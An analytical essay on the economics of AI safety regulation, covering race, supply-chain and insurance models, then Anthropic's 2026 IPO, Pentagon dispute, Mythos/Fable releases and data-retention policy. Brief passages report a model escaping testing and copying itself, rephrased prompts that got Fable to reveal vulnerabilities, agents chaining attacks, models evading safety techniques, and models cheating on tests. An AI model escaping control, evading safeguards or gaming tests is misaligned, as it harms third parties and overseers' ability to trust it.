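The floor of 15 is worth having because it costs the firm 1.67 but reduces the harm to other people by 10. When *β* = 1, investment is proportional to the square root of the loss the firm bears, so a firm that bears a quarter of the harm buys half the data that would be best for society. If the firm had to pay for all the harm, it would choose 20 even without a floor.

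Going slightly beyond the firm's own choice costs it very little. A floor of 11 would raise its cost by only 0.09, because near the cheapest point the extra spending on data almost equals the saving on accidents. Even a tiny innovation offset would then make the strong version of the Porter hypothesis true. This may also explain why studies of modest rules so often find no measurable loss. Each further increase in the floor costs more, until the firm gives up on AI. If the chatbot saved the firm 30 before these costs, the firm would drop it at any floor above about 26.

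Competition between downstream firms raises safety in this model. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. Winning those customers benefits the firm but not the industry. In Tsoy's formulas, the reward for cutting accidents is twice as large for one firm as for the industry when four firms sell moderately similar products. If the firms in this example could agree on a safety level that maximized their joint profit, they would choose about 7 units instead of 10, so a safety agreement among such firms could reduce safety.

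### Why the provider does too little

In Tsoy's main model, the provider loses nothing when a downstream firm's chatbot misbehaves. It has a reason to invest in safety only because a safer AI model saves those firms money, and it can charge them for part of that saving.

Suppose ten firms like the one above each pay the provider a flat subscription. The provider's data suit their work less well than their own, so 25 of the provider's units are worth only 5 of a firm's own, and each firm saves √*n* when the provider buys *n* units. Suppose the provider can bargain for half of these savings. It then receives 5√*n* and pays *n*, so it earns the most by buying 6.25 units. The provider and the ten firms would gain the most in total if it bought 25.

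A rule that forced the provider to buy 25 units would save the firms another 25 in total. The provider would collect 12.5 of this in higher fees but spend 18.75 more on data, leaving it 6.25 worse off. The firms would keep the other 12.5, so the industry as a whole would gain despite the provider's loss. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. The firms would be willing to pay the provider to do more, but each negotiates separately and hopes that the others will pay.

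The rule in this example makes no chatbot safer, because each firm wants 10 units of protection in total and buys less of its own when the provider supplies more. An upstream standard adds safety only if it requires more protection than the firms would have reached anyway, which here would take more than 100 of the provider's units.

The result changes when the provider has many customers, because it collects a fee from each of them for the same data. With the other numbers unchanged, a provider with more than 40 customers does all the safety work itself and the customers add nothing. With 100 customers, it supplies the equivalent of about 13.6 units to each, more than a firm would have chosen alone. Large providers serve thousands of businesses, so an upstream rule may well add safety in practice. In that case a subsidy to the provider would also add safety, at the taxpayer's expense.

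It matters much less who is legally responsible for an accident. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the downstream firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and investment stays the same. New liability raises the incentive to invest, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which weakens that incentive.

Tsoy's model depends on the provider being able to charge more for a safer product, a condition that can be tested. If two AI systems were equally capable and businesses paid no more for the one with fewer accidents, the provider would have no reason to invest in safety. The model also assumes that the AI does not let one firm drive the others out of business, and that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks because nobody can expect them to shrink smoothly with more data.

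### When a weak rule makes products less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a minimum standard can lower safety, which never happens in Tsoy's model. In their simplest version, one company makes a general model and another adapts it for a particular use. Each can add to the safety of the finished product, at a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. Revenue equals the product's final safety, and the companies agree beforehand how to split that revenue.

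With an even split and no regulation, each company adds 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs, or 0.1875. If a law requires only the adapter to deliver a safety level of at least 0.38, the maker can stop investing, because the adapter has to reach 0.38 anyway. The maker then earns 0.19, slightly more than before, while the adapter's profit falls to about 0.05. The law reduces the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.38.

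A floor below 0.375 would change nothing in this example, because the maker would earn more by carrying on as before. A floor above 0.5 could not lower safety. A floor between the two can lower it, because the rule is strong enough for the maker to rely on but weaker than what the companies were already achieving. Laufer and colleagues proved that such a range exists however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets some.

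Minimum safety requirements for both companies can have the opposite effect. Suppose the law requires the maker to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1. Each company adds 0.5 and earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Safety doubles, and each company's profit rises by a third.

The companies could not have reached this result just by promising to invest. Once the maker added its 0.5, the adapter would earn 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, leaving the maker with 0.125, less than it earned at the start. The maker can foresee this, so it would not make the larger investment. The law works as a commitment device, which stops a company from abandoning a plan it wants to be held to. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies openly call for regulation.

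In this case, a mandate makes every regulated firm richer, although none of them had overlooked a profitable opportunity. This requires that the companies be unable to write a contract with the same effect, which is plausible where no court could measure safety well enough to enforce one. It also requires that customers pay for the extra safety. If the safety protects only people who aren't customers, revenue does not rise with it, and both floors only add costs.

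Tsoy attributes the difference between the two models to Laufer and colleagues assuming quadratic costs and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The timing of the bargain seems to matter most. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the companies fix their shares of revenue before anyone invests, so once a floor has fixed the product's final safety, extra work by the maker saves the adapter money but earns the maker nothing. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates afterwards. A floor forces the downstream firms to collect more data, so the provider can charge more for reducing the amount they need to collect.

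Most businesses that use an AI model pay a price set after the developer has trained it, which is closer to Tsoy's account. A long-term revenue-sharing partnership is closer to the backfiring model of Laufer and colleagues. A law that bound only downstream firms would test the two accounts. Cuts to providers' safety work would support the backfiring model, while a move to selling help with compliance at a higher price would support Tsoy's account.

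### Two firms that could both slow down

The supply-chain models leave out the rivalry between frontier developers. Tsoy finds that adding more providers lowers fees but probably leaves safety investment much the same. That may be true for harms such as bad advice about bookings, but it does not hold in models where speed itself is dangerous.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop their AI, from not at all to full speed. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances by itself at a fixed fraction of full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm's capability stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once its capability exceeds that level, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits may strike at any time.

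In an invented example, developing at full speed raises a firm's profit by 30 percent a year, a rival doing the same lowers it by 25 percent, and safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 5 percent a year. If both develop only as fast as safety advances, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow by 2.5 percent. Compared with pacing, racing therefore adds 2.5 points to each firm's annual profit growth but brings a yearly risk of losing everything.

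If that risk is below 2.5 percent a year, both firms race. If it is above 15 percent, a permanent race cannot last, because the leading firm would do better to drop back to the safe pace for a while even against a rival that never slows. The 15 percent is half of the 30 percent growth that a firm gets from its own development at full speed. In general the two limits are

(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*

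where *g* is the speed of safety progress, *α* is the gain from a firm's own development and *β* is the damage from its rival's.

Between the limits, racing and pacing are both stable. Each firm races if it expects the other to race, and slows down if it expects the other to slow down in response. Both would earn more by pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In this range, profit-seeking firms can supply safety without any law if each is sure that the other will slow down when it does and race if it cheats.

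Secrecy weakens that assurance. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before its competitors learn of it. In an extension of the economic model, a firm that breaks away in secret builds up a lead before its rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh derive a formula for how long a secret can last before pacing breaks down. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the limit is about two and a half years at a disaster risk of 5 percent a year, and about six months at 3 percent. They suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the companies, as the testing organisation METR has done, could shorten the delay before rivals find out.

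The model's key assumption is that the firms agree about the danger. A chief executive who puts the yearly risk at 1 percent will race in this example, whatever the true figure is. The theory is hard to refute because it allows both outcomes in the middle range. It would be undermined if a firm accepted that the risk was high, could see that its rival had slowed, and kept racing.

### How much faster a race goes

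*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a similar race between three developers. It covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower developer reaches each dangerous stage better prepared. A developer that arrives early has a better chance of commercial leadership, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys the value of all of them.

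Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a developer accepted it. The answer is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *π* is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize, and *κ* is how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning it. In the main case, *N* is 3 and *r* is 0.25 percent, so *Nr* is 0.75 percent. The discount rate counts three times because each developer bears only a third of the danger that its speed adds. The prize adds about 7.5 percent. A racing developer accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the total hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. A rule that bound all three, and aimed only at their joint profit, would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 points.

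| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate choices, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an input. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed the 50 percent, and chose *κ* so that racing developers would pick it. The other rows are the model's predictions from that starting point. A catastrophe probability of 75 percent is much higher than most estimates, so Gan repeated the exercise with 25 percent. In that case, a common rule lowers the probability to about 4 percent.

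The developers gain from the rule even though the model ignores everyone else's losses. In the main case, their joint payoff, as Gan defines it, is more than three times as high under the common rule as in the race, because they are nearly four times as likely to survive and the delay reduces their payoff only slightly. At the 25 percent starting point, the gain is less than 30 percent. The developers gain because the rule stops each of them from endangering the others. This involves no invention, so it is not an innovation offset.

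In Gan's model, the share of the improvement in safety that comes from removing the reward for arriving early depends on the order in which changes are made. Removing only that reward lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that the common rule brings. If each developer must first bear the full danger it causes, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the reward accounts for only the remaining 39 percent of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65 percent in the main case and 44 percent in the milder one.

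If one developer alone slows to the level that a common rule would set, its two rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction 27 percent as large as the one the rule would achieve. A voluntary promise by all three to slow down would not hold, since each would gain by breaking it.

Gan's result differs from Fudenberg and Koh's here because the two models let firms do different things. Gan's developers choose one level of research and keep to it, so none can punish another for cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other and respond. Which model fits better depends on how quickly real developers could detect a rival's secret progress.

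In Gan's model, requiring every developer to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety instead of 5 percent would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 percent, because developers would respond by raising the share they put into research to 75 percent. Peltzman similarly argued that drivers take more risks in safer cars. With a common rule on speed, the same share for safety would lower the chance of catastrophe to 4 percent. Gan therefore expects little effect on speed from agreements that only audit safety, such as the one that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

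In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two developers to 81 percent with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a related result in a model with one-off decisions. As Gan summarises it, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources from safety towards speed. Their model would be wrong if two developers merged, kept the computing power of both, and did not put a larger share of it into safety.

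In theory, publishing every discovery immediately would slow a race as much as a common rule, because nobody could get ahead and each developer's research would advance a frontier they all share. Gan admits that real releases come late and omit some of the research, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

Gan's results depend mostly on two assumptions. The first is that arriving early brings a lasting commercial advantage, with a one-year head start multiplying a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. If market shares showed that customers soon move to whichever model is best at the time, developers would gain much less from speed. The second is that AI becomes safer with time, because half of the safety learning in Gan's model happens without dedicated computing power. If safety researchers learned mainly by studying the newest and most dangerous AI models, they would gain much less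 from a long delay. With no safety learning, even a common rule would not slow any developer down.

Gan's extreme result is a rule under which developers spend almost nothing on capability research for nearly six years. It is not a reliable forecast, because the model leaves out revenue from customers during that period and breaks down if a full-speed takeoff takes less than about 13 months or carries a risk below about 12 percent. The finding that a developer bears only part of the danger it creates, and so goes faster than its industry would like, doesn't depend on those numbers.

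### Accidents that competition neglects

Competition increases safety in Tsoy's accident model but reduces it in Gan's race model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) helps to reconcile these results by classifying accidents by victim and severity. In Trout's terms, a product accident harms a customer, such as someone who follows bad advice from a chatbot, and a non-product accident harms a third party. Trout also separates small, frequent accidents from rare ones that cost more than 100 million dollars.

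The market gives firms some of the incentive that the law would otherwise have to provide to prevent small, frequent accidents that hurt buyers, at least when buyers can see how safe a product is. Fierce competition may even lead firms to take too much care, if they make their products safer mainly to take customers from one another. But it can also reduce safety research, because that research costs the same however many customers a firm has, and competition leaves each firm with fewer customers.

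The market gives almost no protection against rare disasters that hit third parties. Trout's example is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Managers also tend to neglect such risks, because they often treat a very small probability as zero and may have changed jobs before the disaster happens.

Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if it could not pay for the harm it might cause. The developer described earlier is an example. It is worth 100 billion dollars but might do a trillion dollars of damage, so it bears only a tenth of the expected harm. Under the square-root rule from the travel agency example, it would invest about a third as much in safety as it would if it bore all the harm. This is only an illustration, since Tsoy did not intend the rule for catastrophes.

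Insurance can restore part of the missing incentive. Suppose the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster is again one in a thousand each year, and a safety measure costing 200 million dollars a year would halve it. The measure would save an uninsured developer 50 million a year in expected losses, so it would not be worth buying. An insurer that covered the whole loss would charge a premium of at least a billion a year. If it halved the premium for developers that adopted the measure, they would save at least 500 million a year and would buy it. But no developer would voluntarily pay a billion dollars for cover against losses it could never be made to pay, so the law would have to require the insurance.

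Trout cites studies of environmental damage in which limited assets made firms less careful and compulsory insurance helped. But insurance also gives a firm less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent harm outweigh this effect. Insurers sometimes underprice risks to win business, or help clients avoid liability through token compliance. The US government's support scheme for terrorism insurance charges roughly flat rates, and Trout reports evidence that it has made insurers less careful. In the example above, a flat premium would remove the developer's whole reason to adopt the safety measure.

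It is also uncertain whether the largest developers are judgment-proof. Trout finds little sign of it, and instead attributes any lack of care in the industry to the race for market share, safety research that also benefits rivals, a reputation that all developers share, and overconfident founders. Trout seems right about accidents that cost a few billion dollars, but not about a trillion-dollar disaster, unless the developer is worth more than almost any company in the world.

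Even a company with limited assets may be careful, because a disaster that ended the company would cost its owners all their future profits as well as its current assets. Trout draws on a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which a firm that mainly fears ruinous lawsuits may take more care than society needs, while a firm that mainly fears going broke for lack of sales takes even less care than its limited assets would suggest. A developer that must keep raising money to keep competing looks more like the second kind.

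Trout recommends a narrow insurance mandate that would cover a few major developers and only catastrophic harm to third parties. It would encourage them to form a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly, and would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer it alone owned. A single insurer for the whole industry would have no stake in which developer won the race, and would gain from any research that made all of them safer, much as car insurers gain from the crash tests they fund. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

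The proposal assumes that insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones before a catastrophe has happened. If insurers offered such cover but charged every developer about the same regardless of its safety record, that would be strong evidence that they cannot tell them apart. Private insurers also have limited assets and could not pay out a trillion dollars, so the government would end up insuring the largest losses and would have to set the premiums itself.

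## Anthropic, a company that sells safety

In the economic models of an AI race, a developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. The founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were more hopeful. The seven former OpenAI employees started the company in 2021, mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wants "a race to the top on safety". The company would show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, and AI companies would then compete on safety.

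This theory requires customers to reward a careful developer and rivals to copy it, but copying removes the reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer spends 5 million dollars a year on a safety programme that wins it 8 million in profit from its rivals' customers, leaving it 3 million ahead. If the rivals start similar programmes, those customers have no reason to stay, and the developer ends up 5 million worse off than before it began. It still has to keep the programme, because customers would leave without it. The race to the top could therefore make every developer's models safer without making Anthropic richer. Anthropic could also grow rich while its rivals became no more careful.

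### Revenue and the stock market listing

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, according to its prospectus (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The table gives figures for the second and third quarters of 2026, in billions of dollars unless marked otherwise (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

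| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | 10.6 | 17.5 |
| Operating profit or loss | +0.97 | −0.57 |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and some charges for employees' charitable donations. Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on short-term contracts for computing power, which cost much more than its long-term ones. It also recorded 2 billion dollars in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about 1.4 billion. The net loss for the nine months was 104 billion dollars, but 94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses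 continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

None of these figures separates safety spending from the rest. A hypothetical 500 million dollars of safety spending in the third quarter would have been less than 3 percent of Anthropic's operating expenses, and the change in the price of computing power alone could hide it. The accounts therefore show that a company with a reputation for safety can grow very fast, but not whether its safety work helped or slowed that growth.

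Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in what Stan describes as the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering raised 93.5 billion dollars at 83 dollars a share, and that seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another 26 billion dollars of shares privately. The offer price valued the company at about 1.5 trillion dollars (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

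The shares closed at just over 97 dollars on the first day. Five days later they were trading below the offer price, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). They closed at 91.88 dollars on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). The first-day rise added about 260 billion dollars to the company's value, nearly eight times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. Investors' opinion of Anthropic's safety work cannot have changed that much in a day, so the share price is too erratic to measure how much they value that work.

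Shareholders also have little power to stop the work. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people the company affects and with a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the listing, a trust whose members have no financial stake can generally choose a majority of the board. The founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

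But investors can sell their shares. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* raised the possibility that analysts would call Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first. A low share price would hurt Anthropic, which pays its staff partly in shares and has committed to spend $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure.

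### What business customers say they buy

Businesses seem to choose Claude mainly for programming. The investment site inter.capital cites surveys in which Claude handles 42 to 54 percent of companies' AI coding work and OpenAI about 21 percent. Revenue from Claude Code, a tool that lets programmers hand whole tasks to the model, was running at $1 billion a year in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026.

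The same site lists reliability in regulated industries as another selling point, and credits it partly to Anthropic's legal status, its trust and its published safety research. A bank's purchasing department may plausibly think this way, but market shares do not show why customers buy. A bank may choose Claude because it writes good code, then cite the safety research when justifying the choice to its board.

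Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which describes a monitoring system for business users, includes customers' own reasons for valuing its safeguards. One said that keeping its own logs and encryption keys let its teams meet their obligations to customers, employees and regulators. Another said the safeguards let it use AI in sensitive parts of its business where it could not before. Anthropic chose these statements to promote a product, so they don't show how common such views are. Still, these customers praised the safeguards almost entirely for protecting their own data, and none praised Claude for refusing to help people build weapons.

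The slowdown in the third quarter is a rough test of what keeps customers. Revenue grew by about 5.4 billion dollars, compared with about 7 billion in the quarter before. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an AI writer's close reading of the prospectus, attributes the weaker growth partly to a run of Claude models that users disliked and a strong new model from OpenAI, and also mentions seasonal demand and a rule on keeping customers' data. Anthropic's reputation for safety probably changed less over those months than the quality of its models relative to its rivals'. If so, customers were following the better model, and the reputation for safety did not keep all of them. But revenue still grew by 47 percent in three months, so this was not a severe test.

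Anthropic also cannot pass on to customers whatever it spends on safety. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

### The Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted lawful use of its models, because it objected to their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then announced a ban on Anthropic's technology across the federal government, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security.

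Anthropic sued over the designation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a federal district court largely sided with the company in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

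By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Claude, according to *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). The Pentagon also announced that it would no longer depend on a single AI provider, so Anthropic had lost a privileged position as well as the work. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, and that other customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies that do a lot of business with the government have a reason to hesitate before building their products on a supplier it has blacklisted.

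The gains from the refusal are harder to find. Some private customers may have admired it, and it may have helped Anthropic keep engineers who would not want to build weapons. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, but the company was selling new models and a popular coding tool at the time, so it is unclear how much the refusal contributed. The figures do show that losing the Pentagon's business was a small setback compared with the growth elsewhere.

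Anthropic's safety investment here was the revenue it gave up, and most of the people it protected were not its customers. The buyer wanted fewer limits. Someone who escapes surveillance because of the refusal pays Anthropic nothing and will probably never know about it. An ordinary customer who dislikes a developer's terms goes elsewhere, but this buyer was a government, which can also frighten off the developer's other customers.

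If another developer accepts the terms, the refusal moves the work to a rival without preventing it. A law forbidding these uses for every supplier would have protected the public better and cost Anthropic less, because no rival could have taken the contract on easier terms.

### Mythos, Fable and the export order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it described as too dangerous to release publicly, mainly because of its skill at hacking. It gave selected organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026).

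Anthropic predicted at the time that within 6 to 12 months many other companies might have models of this class and release them without similar safeguards. That prediction fits badly with a race to the top, because it shows that Anthropic did not count on its rivals following its example. It was temporarily giving up sales to the general public to give defenders a head start.

The restriction may not have cost Anthropic much. Mythos Preview was the most expensive major model on the market, and a company short of computing power loses little by selling a costly model only to a few large buyers. Restricted access also makes a model harder to copy. The technology analyst Thompson (2026) points out in the essay *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that developers, mainly Chinese, imitate the leading models soon after release and give the results away, which is a large part of the case against investing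 in companies like Anthropic. A purely commercial company might have released Mythos in much the same way.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of the model with filters, to the public. The stronger Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers. Fable's filters can block questions about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* gives Anthropic's estimate that this happens in under 5 percent of sessions.

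On that estimate, the filters remove at most 2.5 percent of Fable's value to the average customer, if all sessions are equally valuable and an answer from the older model is worth half as much as one from Fable. A security company that met the filters in half its sessions would lose 25 percent. The average loss can therefore be small even if the customers who do the most work on defence lose much more. This rough calculation leaves out the computing power needed to run the filters.

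Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. According to media reports that Roytburg cites, researchers at Amazon had found that rephrasing a question could get Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities, and Amazon had reported this to the White House. Amazon had invested about 8 billion dollars in Anthropic, but it also sells competing models. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code.

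In the second quarter Anthropic earned about 127 million dollars a day. If, for illustration, the suspended models had brought in a tenth of that, each week without them would have cost Anthropic about 90 million dollars, less whatever customers spent on other Claude models instead. By September Anthropic was offering Fable 5 again, along with a newer version, Fable 5.1.

Anthropic had spent months telling officials how dangerous such models were, but the order doesn't prove that warning about danger is bad for business. The facts were in dispute, and the company's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon may have mattered as much. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that the order could also make OpenAI hesitate before its next release. The order is a poor model for safety law because it bound only one company. In Gan's race model, a common rule makes developers better off because it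 holds back all of them. An order that stops one developer while its rivals keep selling models with similar abilities costs that developer money without protecting it from competition.

### Keeping customers' data to catch misuse

Fable also came with a new condition on data retention. Many companies, especially in regulated industries, had contracts for "zero data retention", under which the provider checks each request and answer for misuse and then discards both. From 9 June, Anthropic kept requests and answers for 30 days when customers used Fable or Mythos, even if their contracts promised otherwise. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their data.

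The company had a good reason. A skilled attacker can split a crime into requests that look harmless individually and spread them across sessions and accounts, so a system that keeps no record of past requests cannot detect the pattern. In September Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

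Customers still objected. The day after the release, Microsoft told its employees not to use Fable 5 for work, according to Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026), although Microsoft sells the model through its cloud. Many companies told Anthropic they found it hard to use models that stored their data. Adding a firm that holds their data can require them to notify all their customers and change contracts, and some companies work under rules that restrict who may read legal papers or drug-safety reports. Anthropic also discussed the problem in its prospectus.

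At the beginning of September the company gave way. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to pressure from business customers. Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 companies. Under this system:

- the customer can store the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys
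- automated systems search a rolling window of those records for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop weapons or the use of stolen credentials
- any warning goes to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic reads the conversations

The system entered public testing in late November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage. They also need people to handle the warnings (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*).

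A restriction forced engineers to redesign a process, and the redesign preserved most of the benefit while burdening customers less. This supports something like the weak version of Porter's hypothesis, except that the company imposed the restriction on itself. Support for the strong version is much less clear, because some of the new sales to banks and law firms only recover business that the 30-day rule had put at risk, and customers now bear part of the cost.

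The outcome also had drawbacks for safety. Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention, without the monitoring it had called necessary. The new system also sends warnings to the company whose account is involved. This works well when someone has stolen the company's password, but less well when an employee is using Claude to attack somebody else, because the company may prefer to deal with the matter quietly.

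OpenAI had announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August, a month before Anthropic. The two developers were competing to make safety monitoring acceptable to business customers, which is the kind of "race to the top" Anthropic says it wants. But the customers were asking for privacy, so they rewarded whichever developer could monitor them least intrusively, not necessarily the one that monitored best.

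### What the prospectus tells investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. By Nolan's count, about 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover threats to the business, including a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A model with bad aims could therefore weaken the work intended to detect it. Anthropic added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, which may reduce its ability to measure how well they are aligned.

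Anthropic had a legal reason to be so candid with investors, because a company that lists a danger in its prospectus is harder to sue if that danger occurs. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company said little about the risks to everybody else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. Harm to other people is an externality, which a prospectus covers only to the extent that it might cost investors money.

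Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about extinction, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to accept real costs for safety, because it wanted to look like a normal company. If he is right, its managers expected investors to dislike such costs. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety central to the brand, but advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could delay products or limit what the company earns from its most capable models. The analyst seems right to treat safety as both an asset and a possible drag on revenue.

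Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The same limit applies to Trout's insurance mandate.

Even Anthropic, which is worth 1.5 trillion dollars, might be unable to pay for the trillion-dollar disaster in the earlier example. Most of its value is an estimate of future profits, which a disaster on that scale would probably destroy. The company had about 147 billion dollars in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it raised nearly 118 billion more in November. It could therefore pay roughly a quarter of the damage at once, and perhaps not much more afterwards.

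### Other reasons for Anthropic's success

The simplest rival explanation is that Anthropic makes very good programming tools. Programmers can check within minutes whether code works, and companies can easily see how much time the tools save. If Claude's lead in coding explains most of the revenue, a company careless about safety might have earned as much with the same models. Mowshowitz's account of the third quarter, when growth slowed as users became less happy with the models, fits this view.

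Timing probably helped too. Claude Code reached a large scale just as businesses were starting to trust agents with whole tasks. Its revenue more than doubled between November 2025 and February 2026, before Mythos or the Pentagon dispute was in the news.

The supply of computing power limits how much any developer can sell. Anthropic's costs rose in the third quarter because it was buying computing power at short notice. The companies that bought its shares privately in November include Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which supply the industry with chips or cloud services. A developer with better access to chips can grow faster than an equally good one without it, whatever their safety records.

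None of these explanations rules out safety as a cause, because safety work can improve the code that agents write, for instance by stopping them from cheating on their tests. But Anthropic's best models cheated more often than OpenAI's in Gray Swan's comparison, so this advantage is not unique to Anthropic.

Safety may matter more through recruitment. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, and the company had a safety team before it had a product. If its mission attracted researchers who then built the best coding model, safety caused the success even though no customer paid for it. This seems to me the most plausible way safety helped Anthropic, and also the hardest to measure. Other companies would find it difficult to copy, since only so many talented researchers care strongly about safety.

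### Cynics and critics

Cynics think Anthropic's warnings are advertising, because calling a product too dangerous to sell also tells everybody how powerful it is. Thompson has some sympathy with them, and asks why a company that thought Mythos so dangerous would release Fable two months later, then fight a government that was doing what Anthropic had seemed to want. But he also found Fable very impressive, and could accept that the cautious release was justified. He thinks the company's belief in its own commitment to safety frees it to pursue its business interests aggressively.

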